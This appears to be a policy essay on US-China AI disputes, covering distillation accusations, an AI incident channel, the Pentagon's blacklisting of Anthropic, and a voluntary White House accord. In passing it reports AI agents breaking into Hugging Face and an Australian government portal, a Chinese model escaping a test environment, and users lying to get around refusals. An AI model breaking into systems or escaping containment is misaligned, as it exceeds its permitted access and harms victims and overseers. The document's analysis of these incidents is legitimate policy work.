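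Sources also disagree about how much the copying helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers the copying the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, including better engineering and data.

### Beijing's reply and the penalties so far

The US raised the matter privately before it published the advisory. In July, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the collection could be intellectual property theft. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

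Accepting that some distillation could be wrongful was more useful than a flat denial. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. Washington could instead have presented one well-documented case and set a deadline. Chinese developers seem to have taken the dispute seriously, since some have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

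*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. In November the US restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all such access. The restriction may hurt Moonshot more than a penalty for distillation would, but it applies whether or not a company copied anything.

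American developers can also penalise suspected copiers. The advisory recommends giving them subtly worse answers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that a developer can move them to a weaker model without telling them. Warning signs of copying include round-the-clock use and new accounts that quickly reach their limits.

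An innocent company that runs automated jobs overnight, or a researcher testing a model's safety, could match that description. If the developer secretly switched the researcher to a weaker model, the published results would be wrong and nobody outside the developer would know why. Independent testers should be able to register with developers to avoid this.

### Are copied models more dangerous?

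American accusers warn of different dangers. Anthropic argued in February that copied models probably lose the safeguards that stop people from using them for bioweapons or cyberattacks. In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That concern is about political bias, and a politically biased model could still refuse to help with a bioweapon. The September advisory mainly presents distillation as a threat to American technological leadership.

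Anthropic's argument is partly right. Some safeguards are filters that run outside the model, so a copier never receives them. The original model also learned to refuse some requests, but a copier who collects answers about programming will see few refusals and has little reason to keep them. The copy may therefore become better at programming, including the kind that helps hackers, without learning when to refuse.

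However, a developer that writes all its own training data also has to add safeguards, and can neglect them just as easily. A 2023 experiment suggests that copying is not the main problem. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues took models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and trained them further on ordinary, harmless examples. One set of examples, Alpaca, came from an OpenAI model, so training on it was a form of distillation. Databricks employees had written another set, Dolly, by hand. Training on either set made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

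Tests of Chinese models give mixed evidence on whether copies lack safeguards. The advisory alleges that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of the plainly malicious cyber requests but none of the longer hacking tasks. CAISI found much weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's R1-0528, but its tests can't show that copying was the cause, because DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety than its American rivals.

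A better test would train two versions of one base model to the same level of skill, one on a rival's outputs (distillation) and the other on original data. Testers would give both versions the same dangerous requests. If the distilled version refused less often, the accusers would have evidence that distillation itself makes models more dangerous. Without this evidence, they could still object to a careless developer's model, but their complaint would be about missing safeguards, regardless of where the training data came from.

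Bessent went much further after returning from China in November. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) This is false, because OpenAI has admitted that its own agents attacked Hugging Face and broke into an Australian government portal. Some attackers probably do use Chinese models, but to show this Bessent would need to name a case and explain how investigators identified the model.

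### How governments handle secret evidence

Governments have accused each other of cyberattacks and forbidden weapons for decades, often using evidence they didn't want to publish. Their experience is useful here, but most of the rules they agreed on apply to accusations against states, whereas the September advisory accuses companies and adds only that the Chinese government "likely" knew.

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that when a state is accused of wrongful cyber acts, the accusation "should be substantiated". The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the group's report. But the group didn't define "substantiated", and the norm isn't binding. American and British officials have since said that international law doesn't oblige a government to publish its evidence.

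Governments can publish a lot without revealing their sources. In July 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with hacking Democratic Party organisations. The indictment named the officers and their units and described searches they had made on particular days, but it didn't explain how investigators knew this. Because the officers were in Russia, no court tested the charges. Still, a reporter or another government could investigate the names and dates. The advisory on distillation, by contrast, names no people or accounts. Its warning signs mainly help developers detect future campaigns and are less useful to readers trying to judge past ones.

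**Confidence levels.** American intelligence analysts are supposed to distinguish how probable a claim is from how good the evidence for it is. Under their rules, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, while "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence describes the quality of the sources and reasoning. If the advisory follows this scale, "likely" leaves up to a 45% chance that the Chinese government did not know about the copying. A news report that omits the word makes a much stronger accusation than the advisory does.

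Intelligence agencies can be wrong even when they report high confidence. In October 2002 American agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but it turned out to have no such stockpiles. Much of what they believed about mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not interviewed themselves. Because several reports repeated his story, the evidence looked broader than it was. The distillation advisory could create the same impression if the three agencies took most of their evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI. It would then add little to what the companies had already claimed, so the agencies should state how much they confirmed themselves.

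The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials privately told Russia in 2013 that they suspected a violation and said so publicly in July 2014, but they didn't publicly identify the missile until late 2017. Until then, Russia could claim not to know which missile they meant. After the US named the missile as the 9M729, Russia admitted that it existed but insisted that its range was legal.

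In November 2018 the American director of national intelligence explained how he thought Russia had disguised the violation. He said Russia had tested the missile at well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and at shorter distances from a mobile one. Together, the tests showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range. His explanation gave the public much more information than the accusation alone had, without revealing which satellites or other sources had tracked the tests. NATO's members backed the American finding days later.

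Russia then showed the missile's container to journalists and foreign military officers and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, which they could not verify by looking at the container. A developer accused of distillation could similarly let visitors chat with its model, but the relevant evidence would be its training data and payment records.

The US left the treaty in August 2019 without getting Russia to admit anything. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the US accusation was also right, but the physical evidence emerged only because Russia used the missile in a war.

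Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused member can't refuse. Inspectors need to give only 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. To protect the accused from frivolous demands, the treaty lets members of its governing council block an inspection by a three-quarters vote, and an accuser that abuses the procedure may have to pay for the inspection.

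The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand an inspection of another member, but no country did so in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser risks retaliation, and if the inspectors find nothing, a guilty country can claim that they cleared it. After someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain instead asked the treaty's inspectors to test samples. They confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but didn't say who had used it.

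An AI treaty couldn't copy the rules for chemical inspections unchanged. Those rules let a country protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off its computers, which would hide nearly everything an AI inspector needed to see. Twelve hours' notice would also give the country plenty of time to delete files.

The limited British request is a better example to follow for distillation accusations. Anthropic could show its logs to experts from a third country, who would report only whether the logged requests matched Moonshot's staff. The experts wouldn't need Moonshot's cooperation, although they should let it respond.

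### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have been trying to set up an emergency line for AI since 2023. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Later that year, both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

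The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in 2026. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, leaving chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost the same except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

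As of mid-November, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The two governments had promised another exchange for November, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate round. On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve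 humans, Bessent says*. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither statement describes how the channel would work.

The US and Chinese governments each have to find out about an incident before they can alert the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably hire technical staff. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country is a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

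If an American developer's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's records but left the hospital running, the breach would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The American government might not know about it, since even the Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold. If the developer took as long to warn China as OpenAI took to warn Australia, China could see the delay as an attempt to hide an attack.

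The channel is even less suited to accusations. The governments announced it as a way to warn each other about serious incidents, and neither has announced a duty to answer the other's questions. If the Chinese hospital found the agent first, the Chinese government could complain through the channel, but nothing made public would require the US government to obtain the developer's logs or reply by a deadline. Copying through fake accounts probably wouldn't count as an incident.

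A forum for complaints would help, but it wouldn't be enough. The INF Treaty had a commission for compliance disputes, and American and Russian officials met there in 2016 and 2017 without settling their argument over Russia's 9M729 missile. For AI, the American and Chinese governments could start with named contacts, a deadline and preserved records, which also suit complaints between companies. They would also have to decide whether one government may use the other's answers to justify sanctions. If that is allowed, China is unlikely to admit much, but after Bessent's threats Washington may not want to give up the option.

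## Where company and government interests part

A government that accuses a foreign developer usually has developers at home, and it may not want them examined as closely. Those developers' interests also differ from their government's. The table compares an American developer, the US federal government and foreign governments on five points, with an event to support each entry.

| Point | American developer | US government | Foreign government |
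|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of disclosure | Time to investigate first. OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before telling Australia. | Control over timing. CAISI's first DeepSeek results reportedly stayed inside the government for months. | Immediate notice. Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI's delay. |
| Secrecy of evidence | Private logs. OpenAI let METR and Redwood quote only 30 passages of its agents' reasoning. | Protected sources. The September advisory on distillation contained no logs. | Access. Australia's parliament obtained the messages about the Medicare breach. |
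| Severity of penalties | Light ones for itself. OpenAI is contesting California's lawsuit. | Light ones for safety lapses, heavy ones for defiance. The White House accord has no fines, but the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. | Fines that a large American company would notice. The EU's can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. |
| Treatment of domestic firms | The same limits for its rivals. Anthropic asked Congress for a waiting period that would bind every American developer. | Freedom to grow. Six companies got a voluntary accord instead of a law. | Protection from American pressure. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. |
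| Treatment of foreign firms | Less computing power for Chinese competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI back three export-control bills. | The same. In November it restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips overseas. | Duties for American developers. Australia's government wants an AI safety law in 2027. |

The last column combines governments with different interests. Australia wanted immediate notice because it was the victim. If a Chinese model had broken into the Medicare portal, the Chinese government might have been as slow to share the facts as OpenAI was.

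### The Pentagon as customer and accuser

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

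On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

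The government officially alleged that Anthropic might sabotage its own models. Its only explanation was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied on Anthropic having secret access to Claude after delivery. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press.

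This accusation is weak by the standards that apply between companies. Hegseth had threatened to use the label to punish Anthropic if it refused his contract terms, and he did not say at the meeting that Claude was insecure. He would probably have used the label whether or not Claude was secure, so it is little evidence that Claude is insecure. The Pentagon also kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the label, and the military was still using Claude in the Iran war, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

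The Pentagon had a legitimate worry. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of its product. Nobody elected Amodei, and a commander needs to know in advance what a system will refuse to do. But the Pentagon could have dealt with this by choosing another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

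### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about each other's safeguards

OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Google followed, according to Murgia, in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*

OpenAI claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, "including Anthropic's". It said other developers had reduced their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies (written rules about what customers may do). It said it would instead run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters on, and have security-cleared staff involved.

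In a leaked memo, Amodei told employees that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He wrote that a model can't detect whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is analysing belongs to Americans. Users can often get around a refusal by lying about the data. He also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Amodei later apologised for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his considered views, so readers can't tell which of its claims he still believes.

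Each company identified a weakness in the other's approach. The court's undisputed facts support OpenAI's criticism, because Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy at the Pentagon or directly see how the department used Claude. Amodei's objections are strongest on surveillance. Running models only in the cloud may keep them out of weapons that must work without a connection, but it does not stop anyone from analysing Americans' data.

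The companies also disagreed about the contract's wording. Amodei warned that Hegseth could change the Pentagon policy that requires human control of weapons. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The passage OpenAI published only partly supports this. It gives a date for one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous weapons, but it bans independently directing such weapons only where law or policy "requires human control", without giving a date for that law or policy.

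Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that anyone who distrusts the government's reading of contracts should distrust Anthropic's contractual limits too. The Decoder's *The Pentagon OpenAI Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* says this misses the point, because Anthropic objected to limits that depend on what counts as lawful. Mulligan is right that both companies would need the government to act in good faith. But a breach of a flat ban on mass surveillance is easier to show than a breach of a ban on unlawful surveillance, because the government could interpret "unlawful" narrowly.

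OpenAI soon accepted some of the criticism. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March the company added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. According to Amodei's memo, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. If so, the Pentagon agreed to a restriction from OpenAI close to the one it had refused from Anthropic. It may have done so because OpenAI's ban covers only "deliberate" tracking, which leaves room for surveillance that the government calls incidental.

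OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. Its statement deserves some weight because OpenAI stood to gain from the label. The State Department and other agencies were already replacing Claude with OpenAI's models.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth used two laws to label Anthropic, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. It has won one case and lost the other.

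In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond before the penalty. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any vendor but couldn't use national security as "a blank check" to punish critics.

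The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other label by two votes to one on 25 September. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even without bad intent. The judges wrote that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

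The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but this ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

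The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court gave weight to Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to update it, which is true of every frontier developer. The judges also relied on Claude's past refusals and on the contract dispute, so they might treat a more compliant company differently. But OpenAI insists on running its own safety filters at the Pentagon, and a future defence secretary could object to those. If the ruling stands, a developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may give its largest customer grounds to blacklist it.

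### What the White House accord provides

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Each company promises four layers of control. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the text, these are:

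- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking into systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. None of these provisions covers what a signatory should do if it suspects another. Suppose Northgate and the competitor that suspects it had both signed. The competitor could write to Northgate's board committee or raise the matter at a meeting. Northgate's auditor could check the monitoring log, but the four layers don't require the auditor to answer a competitor or publish a finding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed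 auditor or single testing method, so two signatories could each pass an audit that the other would fail.

The competitor could appeal to the White House, but it may not be impartial. The administration wants all the signatories to keep building and is fighting Anthropic in court, so it might be more receptive to a complaint against Anthropic than to one against a company that Trump favours. Even an impartial White House couldn't impose a penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it isn't legally enforceable.

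The accord gives accusers another promise to cite. If a signatory's agents break into someone else's servers, the victim's logs would be evidence that the signatory's controls had failed. A company could still answer that it had kept its promise by putting the controls in place, even though they hadn't worked.

### Export controls and safety rules together

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to create a power to halt the development of dangerous models in the United States. He also supported three bills, aimed largely at China, that OpenAI supports as well. The Business Times reports that they would require closer tracking of Nvidia AI chips sold abroad, tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

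If the requests for safety rules and export controls are sincere, they depend on each other. CAISI put the American lead over DeepSeek V4 at about eight months. If American developers waited 90 days before using a new model to build the next, and Chinese developers kept their pace, one such wait could cut that lead by about three months. Export controls on chips could restore some of it. A developer that fears both an accident at home and a Chinese lead would therefore want both.

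The same package could also protect the companies' revenue. Cheap open models, many of them Chinese, compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, and their developers need chips to improve them. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China may also become available to American buyers. Domestic rules would bind all the large American developers, so none would fall behind the others by obeying.

A company could support the chip bills out of sincere concern about safety or for profit, so that support is weak evidence of motive. Support for the domestic safety rules is better evidence of sincerity. A company interested only in profit would have little reason to ask for a government power to halt its own models, though it might if it thought Congress would never grant one. Lawmakers are trying to add the chip bills to defence legislation that must pass before the end of 2026. If they succeed and the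 safety rules stall, a clearer test would be whether Anthropic and OpenAI lobby as hard for the rules that restrict them.

American companies differ in their interests here, as governments do. Nvidia signed the White House accord alongside both companies, but it would lose sales under these bills.

### Why each country says it can't slow down

Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's essay gives Chinese officials some reason to think so, because it proposes that American developers wait weeks or months and that Chinese developers go without Blackwell chips for a year and a half.

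A warning that suits American interests can still be right. China's own AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, says that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and asks whether it could escape human control. Eric Xu, a chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" that Americans describe. That approach seems dangerous, and Kimi K3's escape from a test environment suggests that Chinese developers may face those risks soon.

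Many Americans argue that if the US holds back, China will build the most powerful systems first. That would happen only if Chinese developers were close enough to overtake and willing to carry on alone. They are about eight months behind, so a delay of a few weeks wouldn't give them the lead, but repeated delays of 60 to 90 days might, especially if chip controls failed. Thorbecke replies that China already has burdensome AI regulations, so Washington can't use China as an excuse for having none. This is only partly convincing, because a country can regulate AI products strictly without limiting how fast its developers train new models.

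### A game between two governments

The same suspicion affects whether governments reveal dangers at their own developers. Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose to expose or conceal what they know. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B exposes | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A exposes | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A conceals | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

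If B exposes, A gets 4 by concealing and 3 by exposing. If B conceals, A gets 1 by concealing and 0 by exposing. Concealing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore conceal and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both exposed.

If a government earns an extra 2 in public trust whenever it exposes a danger, exposing becomes better for A whatever B does. If B exposes, A gets 5 by exposing and 4 by concealing. If B conceals, A gets 2 by exposing and 1 by concealing. Any gain above 1 would be enough. A penalty above 1 for concealing would work equally well, but no international body can impose it.

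Voters could supply some of that trust. The Business Times reports that public worry about AI and the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections have made safety laws more likely, so American politicians may benefit from being open. Foreign customers could also prefer models from a country that reports its failures. But disclosures can also be used against whoever makes them. California used OpenAI's disclosures in its lawsuit, and a government that admits to a danger may give its rival a reason for sanctions, so the gain could easily be less than 1.

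The model also treats the choice as happening once, whereas governments deal with each other for years. Suppose each exposes its dangers until it catches the other concealing, and then conceals forever. Let d be how much a government values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now, and let q be the chance of catching a concealment in any round. Continued exposure is worth more than concealment when:

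q > (1 − d) / 2d

The chance of getting caught must be above 50% if d is 0.5, but only above 12.5% if d is 0.8. Patient governments could therefore sustain openness without any gain in public trust if each has some way of discovering what the other hides, such as inspections or embedded evaluators.

The model also leaves out developers, even though a government can't expose what its developers haven't told it. It gives both countries the same payoffs, but the leader in AI probably has more dangers to reveal and more secrets to lose by revealing them.

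Perhaps the most important omission is that a government can expose the other country's developers while saying little about its own. In September 2026 the US published detailed charges against six Chinese companies. Three weeks later it responded to that summer's break-ins by American companies' agents with a voluntary accord. Accusing a foreign developer does a government little harm at home, and may even earn it the public trust it was supposed to gain by admitting its own country's failures.
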